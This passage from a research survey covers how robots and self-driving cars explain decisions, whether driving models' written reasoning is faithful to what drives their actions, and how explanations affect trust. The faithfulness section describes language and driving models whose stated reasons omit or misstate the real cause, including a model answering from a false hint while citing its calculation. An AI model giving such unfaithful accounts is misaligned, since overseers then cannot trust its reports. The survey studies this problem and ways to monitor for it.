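*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) takes another approach, which does not require a model of the listener. The planner treats the person's question as a constraint and solves the problem again. If she asks why the Fetch tucked its arm, the planner looks for a plan without tucking and finds none. When a plan does exist under the constraint, she can compare it with the original and may prefer it.

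### Rerunning a decision

*Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) organises research on robot explanations by Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's "ladder of causation". On the first rung, a robot detects regularities, such as a reading that usually comes before a collision. On the second, it predicts the effects of its own actions. On the third, it works out what would have happened if something had been different. The question "Why this instead of that?" belongs on the third rung, and replanning with a constraint is one way to answer it.

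An agent can also explain a decision by changing a fact about the past and rerunning the decision. Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, do this for robots controlled by behaviour trees. Their program builds a causal model of the tree's structure, the information each part reads and writes, and how facts about the world affect each other. The program also records past states.

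In one example, a robot shows a person a sequence of symbols to repeat from memory. The person makes a mistake, and the robot ends the exercise. A caregiver asks why it didn't show the sequence again. The program goes back to that moment, tries different values for the facts that could have influenced the decision, and recalculates the decision. It finds that the person's estimated frustration was 0.8, and that at 0.7 or below the robot would have repeated the sequence.

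Unlike a log, a rerun shows which facts the decision depended on. However, the answer is only as accurate as the causal model, much of which engineers have to supply by hand. The robot's components must also be deterministic, meaning they always produce the same result from the same inputs. Otherwise a rerun could differ by chance.

### A robot that learns what a pothole is

A robot cannot cite a cause it has no concept of. Marfil and colleagues imagine a robot that carries a box behind a person, drives into a pothole it did not detect, and drops the box. The robot's internal simulator continuously predicts what its sensors should register. It had predicted a smooth ride, but the motion sensor recorded a jolt.

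The mismatch prompts the robot to search for possible causes, perhaps in an ontology or with the help of a language model. The robot then replays the event in the simulator with each candidate cause. It might try potholes of various depths and positions until the simulated jolt matches the recorded one. The robot gives the person the best match as an explanation and adds it to its own knowledge, which it can use to avoid the next pothole.

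A match does not prove the robot has found the cause, because driving over a cable might produce a similar jolt. Marfil and colleagues expect later experience and conversations with people to confirm or refute the explanation. They also say that one of the hardest unsolved problems is converting between the simulator's numbers and the symbols in the knowledge base.

Learning also complicates questions about the past. Suppose someone asks a week later why the robot did not slow down. The robot now knows about potholes and has a reason to slow down for them, but the true answer is that it had no concept of a pothole at the time. A program can give that answer only if the log records when the robot acquired each concept. Luckcuck and colleagues think their design would also suit agents that learn new plans, as long as the explainer has access to those plans. But a proof about the old set of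 plans does not cover a new one, so engineers would have to run the model checker again.

### When a learned component chose the action

Luckcuck and colleagues limit neural networks to narrow tasks, such as recognising objects in images. Even so, the rover's answer about waypoint B stops at the network's label, "obstacle", without explaining how the network arrived at it. The self-driving car's answer about the red light has the same limitation.

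The gap is wider if a network also chooses movements. Suppose the agent decides to go to C and calls a neural network to do the driving, and the network swerves left around a drum. The agent can still explain why the rover went to C, but if someone asks why it swerved left and not right, the agent can report only that the driving network produced that command. Winikoff's method can't answer the second question at all, because turning left and turning right are not options in the agent's plans.

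Love and colleagues offer a partial solution, because their method can rerun a component with different inputs without looking inside it. If the network drives straight ahead once the drum is removed from its input, the drum was the reason it did not do so before. This works well if the inputs are readable quantities, such as the distance to the nearest drum. If the input is a camera image, somebody first has to decide how to remove the drum and what to put in its place.

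Marfil and colleagues describe a related method that uses a simpler, readable model to suggest a situation in which a controller would act differently. The method then runs the original controller in that situation to see what it does. This reduces the risk Rudin warned of, that an imitation explains something other than the original, because the action in the new situation comes from the original controller. Both methods show which inputs mattered, but not how the network combined them.

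The nuclear inspection robot had a similar division of labour. Its navigation program uses probabilistic methods that AJPF cannot check, although it is not a neural network. In simulation, the program often steered the robot too close to walls and other objects, and the agent stopped it. The agent's plan gives the reason for each stop, an obstacle within 5 centimetres, but not why the navigation program steered there. Benjumea and colleagues adjusted the program's settings to avoid unsafe areas, but the agent still had to intervene several times.

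## When an explanation does not report the real cause

An agent's log can show why a rover set off for a waypoint, but not why the neural network driving it made it swerve left on the way. Some newer driving models generate a reason, such as "Stop because the light is red", before they plan a path. This reason helps an investigator only to the extent that it is faithful, meaning that it states what actually caused the car to stop.

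*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of how a written explanation can omit the real cause of an answer. A language model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 centimetres. It calculates that the third side is 13 and adds the three sides to get 30. If the prompt also falsely states that the sides add up to 32, the model may answer 32 because of that statement, but present its calculation as the source and never mention the statement.

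Barez and colleagues therefore require a faithful explanation to include every important cause and only steps that affect the result. They prefer sound reasoning but do not strictly require it, since a model may really have reasoned badly. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for the written reasoning of language models, instructs evaluators to accept a wrong intermediate conclusion if the text "truthfully represents a flawed but genuine reasoning" path.

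### Two cars at a red light

Suppose two cars stop at every red light and display "Stopping because the light is red". In the text-driven car, the camera image determines the sentence, and the sentence determines the braking. In the camera-driven car, the image determines both directly, so the sentence has no effect on the braking.

| Car | Causal paths |
|---|---|
| Text-driven | image → sentence → braking |
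| Camera-driven | image → sentence, and separately image → braking |

Suppose one car brakes according to its written explanation and another brakes according to its camera image. An observer at traffic lights cannot tell them apart, because each car's explanation always matches its braking. An engineer can distinguish them by replacing the explanation at a green light with "Stopping because the light is red" and leaving the image unchanged. The text-driven car stops and the camera-driven car drives on, so the explanation had no influence on the camera-driven car's brakes.

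In real systems, the action may depend both on the stated reason and directly on the input. If *x* is the input, *r* the stated reason and *a* the action, then *a* = *f*(*x*, *r*). Changing *r* while holding *x* fixed measures the influence of the stated reason. If the action changes when *x* varies and *r* is held fixed, the input also affects the action directly.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call a driving model mechanistically faithful if the input influences the action only through the stated reasons. If someone changes the stated reason from "keep lane" to "turn right", the planned path must turn right, whatever the cameras show. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the reasons fit the scene, each other and the action. With a perfect judge, a mechanistically faithful model would pass every check for this consistency,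 but so would a model that chose its action directly from the camera images and gave reasons that fit.

Deleting a reason to test whether it caused an action can mislead if the action has several sufficient causes. A car facing both a red light and a pedestrian will remain stopped if an engineer deletes either one from its reasons, because the other is enough to stop it. She has to delete both to see their effect.

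An explanation can also name the right cause without being part of the causal path. The red light did make the camera-driven car stop, and turning the light green would confirm this. But the car's design does not guarantee that its explanations will keep matching the cause of its braking, so the network might brake for a shadow and still write that the light was red.

### Faithful but false

An engineer can run the same test on an explicit model, as with the thruster entry in the UX-1. The test can show that an entry caused the action, but not whether the entry was true.

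Barez and colleagues imagine a car whose vision system registers a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while its written reasoning reports "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who trusted that sentence would look for a detection failure. A planner that acted on an explicit model would have left a log entry reading "sign", which would lead them to the faulty classifier because it accurately recorded the basis for the decision, even though the object was a cyclist. The changing labels in the log of Uber's car in Tempe were useful for the same reason. An outdated entry, such as the UX-1's for a jammed thruster, can also accurately record what a system based its decision on.

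An explanation can cite a true entry in the knowledge base that did not cause the action. Suppose a rover's knowledge base correctly lists a drum on the right, but its driving network steers left because of a shadow. A program that searches the knowledge base for a reason will find the drum and cite it. If an engineer deletes the drum entry and replays the same camera images, the rover will still swerve left.

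*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA survey of 171 papers on reasoning in self-driving cars, warns that perception errors can pass through a well-structured chain of reasoning, and that text can look like reasoning even when a separate planner produced the action.

### An expert thinking aloud

MIRIAM, a chat program for people who operate underwater vehicles, is a harder case because its explanations come from a readable model that does not control the vehicle. In *Explain Yourself*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) had an expert watch videos of missions and explain aloud what the vehicle was doing, then turned these comments into a decision tree. When an operator asks why the vehicle is doing something, the program compares the tree with the mission's status and history and lists the possible reasons. It labels each one as high confidence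 (above 80%), medium (40% to 80%) or low.

In one example, an operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling up. MIRIAM gives two reasons with medium confidence: the vehicle may be getting a GPS fix or moving to its safe depth of 5 metres. When the operator asks again later, the program has more information and gives only the GPS fix, with high confidence. It also answers a "why not" question by explaining that the vehicle may not take GPS fixes on the way to its next point.

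These answers are post-hoc explanations, even though the tree they come from is readable, because the vehicle's control software does not use the tree. If an engineer changed the tree to allow GPS fixes in transit, the vehicle would behave exactly as before. An operator could easily mistake the answers for a log of what caused the vehicle's actions.

An expert's explanations of an autonomous system may still be correct. An expert who knows that the control software forbids GPS fixes in transit can report that rule accurately, and an engineer could check it by lifting the restriction in the software. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method works with any kind of control software, including complex neural networks. With a neural network, though, the expert would be guessing at the reasons from the outside.

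The confidence labels express how likely a reason is if the tree is right, so they do not cover the risk that the tree is wrong about the vehicle. After a software update, the program could give a false reason with high confidence. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues describe the design without testing its answers against the vehicle's actual decisions.

### Contradicting a driving model

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes in images and text and outputs movements, often with written reasoning. Barez and colleagues examined 37 papers on autonomous systems that used written reasoning and found that the central claims of 14 relied on this reasoning to reveal how the model decides.

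Much of the research from 2026 tests NVIDIA's openly available Alpamayo models, which write a short reason and then plan the car's path for the next few seconds. The part that plans the path receives camera information as well as the text, so it can plan a path without using the stated reason. Alpamayo-1.5 has had more training than the earlier Alpamayo-R1, partly to make its text and path agree.

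In one experiment in *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a car is accelerating straight through a green light. The researchers replaced the driving models' own reasoning with five contradictory accounts, including that the light had turned red and the car must brake at once, that it should turn left, and that it should turn right. Alpamayo-1.5 planned nearly the same path every time, as did OpenREAD when it had camera images. Without the images, OpenREAD's paths began to follow the text.

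This result is striking but comes from a single scene. The inserted text also had no effect on Alpamayo-1.5's path when the researchers withheld both the images and the record of the car's recent motion. Chembu and colleagues conclude that the model's planner never uses the reasoning. However, other researchers have changed the same model's path with text alone, so the inserted text may not have properly reached the planner.

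The Uber study *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning text while the model drove along an empty simulated street. When the new text described a car in the way, the model travelled 20.1 metres less in 5.9 seconds than with its own reasoning. When the text described a pedestrian, it travelled 14.9 metres less. As a check on the method, the study also removed the model's own text and put it back unchanged, which did not alter the planned path.

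They then put real obstacles on the simulated road and inserted text stating that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. The car had stopped every time with its own reasoning. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three of four. It still stopped for a car blocking the lane. The text therefore influenced the model most when the obstacle was hard to see.

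These effects are probably larger than they would be on a real road. Alpamayo learned from real driving footage, so the simulator's unfamiliar images may have influenced it less, and the text more, than they would in real driving. Nguyen and colleagues treat these effect sizes as upper limits, but think the effects would have the same direction elsewhere.

The results were very different for ORION, a model that had learned in the same simulator. Its stated intention to speed up, slow down or hold its speed matched what it did 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the situation, which was generally better than the Alpamayo models. But inserted text affected ORION's driving regardless of what the text meant. One text made ORION slow down, and shuffling its words into nonsense barely changed the effect. The original text shortened the planned distance by 0.437 metres on average, and the shuffled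 one by 0.429. A string of repetitions of the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.846 metres.

### How much the text matters

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) compared each change of meaning with a harmless paraphrase as a control. Because a shift of half a metre means little by itself, they also compared each effect with how far the planned path moved when they blanked the model's cameras.

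A separate test on the models' unedited output checked whether a car whose text announced a move to the left or right ended up on that side. The table gives the results for three models on real driving footage. The percentages in the last two columns are shares of the camera effect, after subtracting the effect of a paraphrase.

| Model | Path ended on the stated side | Effect of rewriting the decision | Effect of deleting the text |
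|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 (89%) | 10% | 26% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 (49%) | 15% | 7% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 (46%) | 19% | 0.2% |

AutoVLA's text matched its driving most closely, but the meaning of that text had the least influence on the driving. On a second set of scenes, the two matched even more often, in 187 of 202 cases. Like ORION, AutoVLA resembles the camera-driven car, because its text and actions agree mostly through responding to the same images. Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's text changed its path hardly more than rewording the text did. A false decision in the text can push this model off course, but in ordinary driving it seems to plan much the same path without a stated reason.

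The low match for the Alpamayo models, about what a coin toss would give, may be partly due to the method. Manalu and colleagues judged left and right by where the planned path ended, but if a road bends to the right, a car can move left within its lane and still finish to the right of where it started. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, note that a curve can look like a lane change in raw coordinates, so they had people judge Alpamayo-1.5's paths relative to the road. They found that 74 of 100 paths carried out the stated manoeuvre.

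Those 100 remained from a set of 150 after Yu and colleagues excluded cases in which the text itself was unreliable. Of the 50 excluded texts, 43 made claims about the scene that the images did not support. In one, the model kept its distance from a car "directly ahead in our lane", but the car was in the next lane. The model's texts were reliable much more often when it was following another car (40 of 52) than when it was changing lanes (16 of 42).

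A false claim of this kind may still be faithful. Alpamayo may have misjudged which lane the other car was in and slowed down for that reason, or it may have located the car correctly when it planned the path and made the mistake only in the text. An engineer has to run further experiments to find out which happened, whereas with an explicit model she could look up the entry the planner used.

Even a behavioural check can be useful for safety. For the 100 reliable texts, seven of the 26 paths that did not match their text were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. Yu and colleagues therefore propose monitoring for mismatches while the car drives. This requires detecting only that the text and the path disagree, not determining which reflects the model's real reasons. Such a monitor would miss unsafe paths that match their text, and false alarms are common.

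Manalu and colleagues also changed the scene instead of the text, by erasing the object that a model had named as its reason, such as a stopped truck, and running the model again. The new text never cited the missing object as a reason, which is evidence that the models' stated reasons depend on what the cameras show. But the new path did not always match the manoeuvre in the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from moving right to moving left while its path stayed about the same.

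*Lost in Fog* (2026), by Priyadershi and Frtunikj, offers weaker evidence of a link between text and action. When they disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor input, the path deviated 5.3 times as far when the explanation changed as when it did not. A sudden change of explanation could therefore serve as a warning. But fog alters the camera images, which the model uses to produce both the text and the path, so the same result could occur even if the text had no influence on the path.

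### An obstacle in the model but not in the plan

A model can describe a hazard correctly and still plan a path through it. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) placed stationary obstacles in front of Alpamayo-1.5 in a simulator. In 58.1% of its plans, the car's path crossed the space the obstacle occupied, although the model's text often mentioned the obstacle. A simple classifier that read the model's internal image data could also distinguish these scenes from otherwise identical ones without an obstacle, scoring 0.998 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

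The planned distance depended mainly on the car's recent speed. In 273 real scenes, it correlated at 0.645 with speed and at only 0.009 with the distance to the nearest object ahead. An explanation that cited only the obstacle would therefore have left out the main influence on the plan. Barez and colleagues would call that explanation incomplete, even if the obstacle had a small effect.

In another test, the researchers took a stopped car 8 metres ahead and turned it sideways. The share of the model's reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, while the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. Turning the car also changed the image, so this test does not isolate the effect of the text. But giving the model reasoning from other scenes also affected the planned distance less than any other change the researchers tried.

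Without retraining the model, Cercola and colleagues then added a calculation that used the obstacle's exact position to steer the plan towards stopping short of it. The share of plans that ran into an obstacle fell from 58.1% to 14.5%, and all the remaining cases involved obstacles only 8 metres away. In 24 simulated drives where the car had to brake for a stopped vehicle, collisions fell from 13 to none. In the real scenes, the correlation with the object's distance rose to 0.678, and the correlation with speed fell to 0.177.

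The added calculation works like an entry in an explicit model that the planner has to use. It would make "stopping for the obstacle 20 metres ahead" a much more faithful explanation, because a different distance would produce a different plan. However, the researchers had to supply the exact position. When they estimated it from the model's own image data instead, the method worked well in the simulator they had tuned it for but failed in a second one.

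### Training for consistency

Rewarding a model for driving well does not reliably improve its explanations. When Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo before and after such training, its planned paths had often improved while its explanations stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a model of their own with an additional reward from Pinocchio, a second network that checks whether the scene, the stated reasons and the planned path are consistent.

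With Pinocchio, all parts of the output were consistent with each other in 61.4% of cases on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, compared with 43.4% for a version rewarded only for accurate paths and 57.5% for one rewarded for reasoning like an expert's. The average distance between the planned path and a human driver's rose slightly, from 4.17 metres with the accuracy reward alone to 4.32 with Pinocchio.

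They also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 images. The new model both named the hazard and planned a suitable response in only 7.6% of cases, though this was better than Alpamayo-1.5's 4.6%.

The gains are only in behavioural faithfulness. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model could produce perfectly consistent text and still choose its path in some other way. Google's Gemini model both provided the judgements from which Pinocchio learned and scored the results, so part of the gain may reflect how Gemini judges. Editing the trained model's reasons, as Manalu and colleagues did with other models, would be a stronger test.

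### When to believe an explicit model

An explicit run-time model deserves more trust than a reasoning trace if the system has to use that model to choose its actions. Engineers can ensure this by giving the planner the model's entries but no camera images, then check it by editing entries and seeing whether the plan changes. For a system like Alpamayo-1.5, they have to measure the influence of its reasoning trace separately for each kind of scene, and the effects found so far range from no visible change to a collision with a pedestrian. None of the 2026 studies compared an explicit model with a reasoning trace in the same car, so the argument for the explicit model is based on how the two designs work.

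An explanation can be readable without giving the real cause of a decision. MIRIAM's decision tree is easier to follow than any neural network, but it does not control the vehicle, just as the meaning of ORION's text does not control the car. An explicit model can also explain only the decisions that the system makes using it.

If the action depends on the model, errors in the model can cause wrong actions. Nguyen and colleagues describe a trade-off in which coupling the text closely to the action makes the text faithful but also lets its errors affect braking, as when Alpamayo-1.5 hit pedestrians after reading that the road was clear. A knowledge base carries the same risk. If the perception system records a cyclist as a sign, a planner that uses only the knowledge base has no other way to detect the cyclist.

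An emergency brake that reads the radar directly could protect the cyclist, but it would bypass the model. The car's explanations could remain faithful if the log recorded each time the brake took over. Otherwise, a program that searched the model for a reason might wrongly report that the car stopped for the sign.

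## Whether explanations change trust

A passenger in a self-driving car usually cannot check whether the reason on its display is what made the car brake. The explanation may still change how much she trusts the car, how well she understands it and how she relies on it, and it can improve one of these while reducing another. For example, a display that reads "Cameras unreliable in this fog" could help her understand the car better but make her trust it less. If she then takes the wheel because she drives better than the car in fog, she also relies on it more appropriately. A researcher who measured only trust would conclude that this explanation had failed.

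### A correlation of 0.2

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined the results of 90 studies from 2017 to 2024, which they selected from 1,305 search results. They found an average correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable an AI system was and how much its users trusted it.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with variation in the other. A correlation of 0.2 therefore means that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. The other 96% depends on other factors, such as how well the system works and what people thought of it beforehand. Suppose half the participants in an experiment receive explanations and the correlation is 0.2. If we pick one person from each half at random, the one with explanations will trust the system more in about 61% of cases, compared with 50%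 by chance.

Atf and Lewis call the relationship "moderate" in their abstract, but it is weak by the scale they use later, on which moderate correlations start at 0.3.

The results also differ widely between studies. Atf and Lewis report an I² of 78%, which means that about 78% of the variation in the results reflects real differences between the studies and the rest is chance. They estimate that the true correlations have a variance of 0.009 (a standard deviation of about 0.095), which implies that most lie between roughly 0 and 0.4. Explanations therefore have almost no connection with trust in some settings, and account for about 15% of the variation in trust in others. The narrow confidence interval that Atf and Lewis give, 0.174 to 0.218, applies only to the average correlation, so a company that adds explanations to its delivery robot cannot use it to predict the effect on its own customers.

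Sixty of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires. The other 30 used qualitative methods such as interviews and observation, and it is unclear how these yielded correlations comparable with the rest. Questionnaires record people's opinions of a system, and reported trust predicts behaviour poorly. If participants rate the explanations and their own trust on the same form, someone who likes the system may rate both highly. Atf and Lewis treat explainability as the cause and trust as the effect, but their combined figure does not separate experiments that varied the explanations from surveys that only asked about them.

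Even very good explanations could produce a low average correlation. If people's trust were perfectly calibrated, honest explanations would raise trust in good systems and lower it in bad ones, so the two effects would partly cancel out. Atf and Lewis cite a similar point from Rudin and colleagues, who write that interpretable models may create distrust and simply let users work out whether to trust them.

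### Watching a robot decide

In *Improving Robot Transparency* (2017), Theodorou and colleagues had people watch a small wheeled robot move around. Some could also see a live diagram of the robot's plan, which highlighted its current goal and the action it had selected. People with the diagram described what the robot was doing and why more accurately. This is good evidence that showing people the decision process improves their understanding, but the experiment did not test whether they trusted the robot more or relied on it more sensibly.

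*A Tale of Two Explanations* (Edmonds et al., 2019) measured trust directly. Its robot had learned from human demonstrations to open medicine bottles with safety caps, using a model of the forces its gripper should feel and a grammar of steps such as grasp, push and twist. Participants watched the robot with different explanations: a live view of the steps, a live view of the forces, both, or a short written summary. The live views produced more trust than the summary. However, the explanations that raised trust most did not match the kinds of knowledge that most helped the robot open bottles. A designer who chose explanations by their effect on trust might therefore leave out of them the knowledge that mattered most to the robot's success.

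Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, varied the amount of information while keeping the robot the same. Twenty-five people steered a robot arm with a game controller, and software guessed from their movements which object they wanted. The arm's motion was a weighted mixture of the person's command and the software's own:

*u* = (1 − α)*u*ₕ + α*u*ᵣ

Here *u*ₕ is the person's command, *u*ᵣ is the robot's, and α rises from 0 towards 1 as the software becomes more confident of its guess. When the guess is wrong, the arm pulls towards the wrong object and the person has to steer against it, often without knowing why it is pulling that way.

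Some participants received feedback on the robot's guess about which object they wanted. The simple visual version drew a box around the guessed object. The detailed version drew a box around every candidate and showed the robot's confidence in each. Two other versions were spoken, and in the detailed one the robot might say it was 60% confident about the bottle and 40% about the cup. All four versions reported the guess that drove the arm, so they were by design faithful about the robot's goal.

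With feedback, the robot's guess matched the person's intention better, and people made fewer corrections. Showing the full set of possibilities did not consistently improve either the match or trust. The version people preferred depended on the task.

| Favourite version | Putting groceries on shelves | Sorting rubbish from a cluttered table |
|---|---|---|
| Visual, detailed | 52% | 16% |
| Visual, simple | 24% | 48% |
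| Spoken, simple | 12% | 16% |
| Spoken, detailed | 0% | 8% |
| Assistance without feedback | 8% | 4% |
| Joystick only | 4% | 8% |

Belsare and colleagues recommend matching the amount of information to the task. When six objects are crowded together, people probably don't want to read a box and score for each one while steering. The study had only 25 participants, all from a university campus, but the reversal between the two tasks is large, with 13 people preferring the detailed display for the shelves and only four preferring it for the sorting.

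Other recent experiments give less reason to expect an effect on trust. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a home healthcare robot contradicted a person's memory, and the researchers varied how transparent and how sociable the robot was. None of the five measures of trust changed significantly, including how transparent people thought the robot was (*p* = 0.748). Participants may therefore have barely noticed the difference in transparency, which makes the experiment weak evidence that transparency has no effect on trust.

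*Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (2025) compared four versions of a coaching robot. Transparency here meant information about privacy, not reasons for decisions.

| Information about privacy | User control | Robot takes the initiative | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | Yes | 4.81 |
| Low | Yes | No | 4.46 |
| High | No | No | 4.10 |
| Low | No | Yes | 3.96 |

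Versions with user control scored about 0.6 points higher on average than those without it, while versions with more information scored only about 0.25 points higher than those with less. The experiment tested four of the eight possible combinations of the three features, so it cannot fully separate their effects. Control might, for example, help mainly when the robot also gives plenty of information. Still, the results suggest that people care more about being able to change what a robot does than about being told what it is doing.

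Explanations may work better when the robot takes account of the listener. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) cites work in which robots' explanations failed to improve people's understanding or decisions, and other work in which explanations at several levels of detail improved comprehension.

### Telling a driver how and why

In *Why Did My Car Just Do That?*, Koo and colleagues (2015) had drivers use a simulated car that could brake automatically and played a message before it did. A "how" message described the action ("The car is braking"), and a "why" message gave the reason ("Obstacle ahead"). Some drivers heard both.

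| Message | Driving | Drivers' reaction |
|---|---|---|
| How only | Poor | Less favourable than to "why" |
| Why only | Better | Preferred |
| How and why | Safest | More negative feelings |

Drivers drove most safely with the "how and why" message but preferred the "why" message, so a manufacturer that chose between them by asking customers would have chosen the less safe option. One explanation is that two pieces of information are harder to process just before an emergency, even when they help.

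The timing of an explanation also matters. In *Look Who's Talking Now!* (Du and colleagues, 2019), 32 people rode in a simulated self-driving car that explained its actions beforehand, afterwards or not at all, or gave its reason and let them approve or reject the action. Explanations before the action were associated with higher trust and a stronger preference for the car, but made no difference to anxiety or mental workload. A late explanation can still tell passengers what happened, but only after they have felt the car swerve without knowing why. Many of the explanations that engineers extract from logs come after the action, so they suit investigators much better than passengers.

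### A good drive with a bad explanation

Koo and Du studied correct explanations, but learned driving models often give incorrect ones. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) tested how people react to these by showing 232 people videos of a simulated car handling situations such as a cyclist on a suburban street or a pedestrian jumping into the road. Each person saw nine scenarios in three versions. The car's explanation was correct in the first version, described the action correctly but gave a wrong reason in the second, and got both wrong in the third. The car drove identically, lawfully and without mistakes in all three.

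Errors in the explanations lowered people's comfort in relying on the car, their willingness to leave it in control and their satisfaction with the explanation. They also lowered people's confidence in the car's driving ability, although the driving had not changed. Errors mattered more where the potential harm was greater. Getting both parts of an explanation wrong had a larger negative effect than getting only the reason wrong. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), a longer account of the experiment, reports that this order was very consistent across scenarios and that comfort was middling to low even when the explanations were accurate.

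Whether the viewers were right to mark down the driving depends on whether the explanations were faithful. If a car brakes for a pedestrian but announces a red light, it may have mistaken something for a red light and stopped in time by luck, in which case a viewer has good reason to trust it less. If the explanation had no influence on the braking, the mistake reveals little about the driving and doesn't justify the loss of trust. A company whose car drives well could therefore lose passengers' trust by adding an explanation system that performs worse than the car.

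Kaufman and colleagues' result is strongest as a comparison between good and bad explanations. The experiment had no version without explanations, so it cannot show whether accurate explanations were better than none. Because people watched every scenario in all three versions, the errors probably stood out more than they would on an ordinary trip. The participants were also young (23.6 on average), mostly women, and at no risk from the simulated car.

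### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

A wrong explanation can reduce people's trust only if they notice the error. Anyone who can drive can spot the error when a car turns left and its explanation describes a right turn. Kaufman and colleagues contrast driving with specialised tasks such as medical diagnosis, and cite an experiment by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-expert users tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system anyway. Passengers may likewise believe a wrong explanation when it refers to something they cannot see, such as a cyclist behind a van.

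Over-reliance means following a system when it is wrong, and people can do it even when the system gives no explanation. For *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues filled a building with artificial smoke, set off the fire alarm and had a robot lead people away. All 26 participants followed it, although half had watched the same robot navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

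Explanations can make people rely more on wrong advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

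A hypothetical example shows when explanations do harm. People answer yes or no in 100 cases with advice from a system. Without explanations, they follow 85% of its correct advice and 50% of its wrong advice. With explanations, they follow 95% of the correct advice and 80% of the wrong advice.

| System is right in | Correct decisions without explanations | Correct decisions with explanations | Wrong advice followed, without and with |
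|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cases | 78 | 80 | 10 and 16 |
| 60 cases | 71 | 65 | 20 and 32 |

For the better system, explanations increase the number of correct decisions even though people follow six more pieces of wrong advice. For the worse system, they clearly reduce the number of correct decisions. On these figures, explanations help only if the system is right more than 75% of the time. In an experiment with a very accurate system, explanations can therefore improve decisions overall while an increase in over-reliance goes unnoticed. This may partly explain why, as Kaufman and colleagues describe, explanations reduced over-reliance in some studies and increased it in others.

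Showing people how a model works can make its errors harder for them to spot. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a simple model, and showed some of them how it calculated each price. These people understood the model better, at least when it used only a few facts about each apartment. But in some cases they were worse at noticing and correcting a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

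Atf and Lewis describe an experiment by Ayoub and colleagues in which explanations raised trust in a model more for false claims about COVID-19 than for true ones. Atf and Lewis treat this as a warning about over-reliance, but it shows over-reliance only if trust also rose where the model was mistaken. If the model had correctly labelled the false claims as false, people were right to trust it.

### Making it easier to check

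People have little reason to check an explanation if checking it takes as much effort as doing the task themselves. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. Over-reliance depended on how difficult the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much money a correct answer earned. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard and the explanation made checking much easier, for example by marking a route that people could follow by eye.

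Luckcuck and colleagues want their rover to show the operator a picture of a supposed obstacle, which works in a similar way. She can see at a glance whether it is a drum or a shadow. A sentence such as "There is an obstacle between A and B" gives her nothing to check unless she looks at the camera feed herself. The request to open a cabinet is also easy to check, because the passer-by can see whether the cabinet blocks the way.

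Designers can also make people think before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tried several ways of doing this, including having people make their own decision first and making them wait for the system's suggestion. In an experiment with 199 participants, these measures reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. People who generally enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. Participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, which is a problem for any company that judges its explanations by customer satisfaction.

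A passenger in a moving car cannot make her own decision before seeing the car's. Deciding first better suits slower work, such as that of a remote operator who has to judge whether a stopped robotaxi may drive on. An indication of how reliable the car is at that moment may help the passenger more. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* that showing the system's confidence in each prediction helped people calibrate their trust but did not, on its own, make their decisions more accurate. Such an indicator works only if the system's confidence is accurate. A car that misreads a cyclist as a sign with 95% confidence would discourage its passenger from intervening.

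The experiments behind these remedies did not use real self-driving cars in traffic, where a wrong decision could injure someone. Over-reliance could be stronger in traffic, because long stretches without incident give people little reason to stay alert, or weaker, because the stakes are higher.

### What people say about driverless cars

Most members of the public have never received an explanation from a robot, so their attitudes come from other sources. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, published in November 2026, found that Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. AutoSpies' *The Verdict Is In* (2026) lists the other countries as France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Singapore, Spain and the United States. Singapore was the outlier, with 43% of people positive about the technology.

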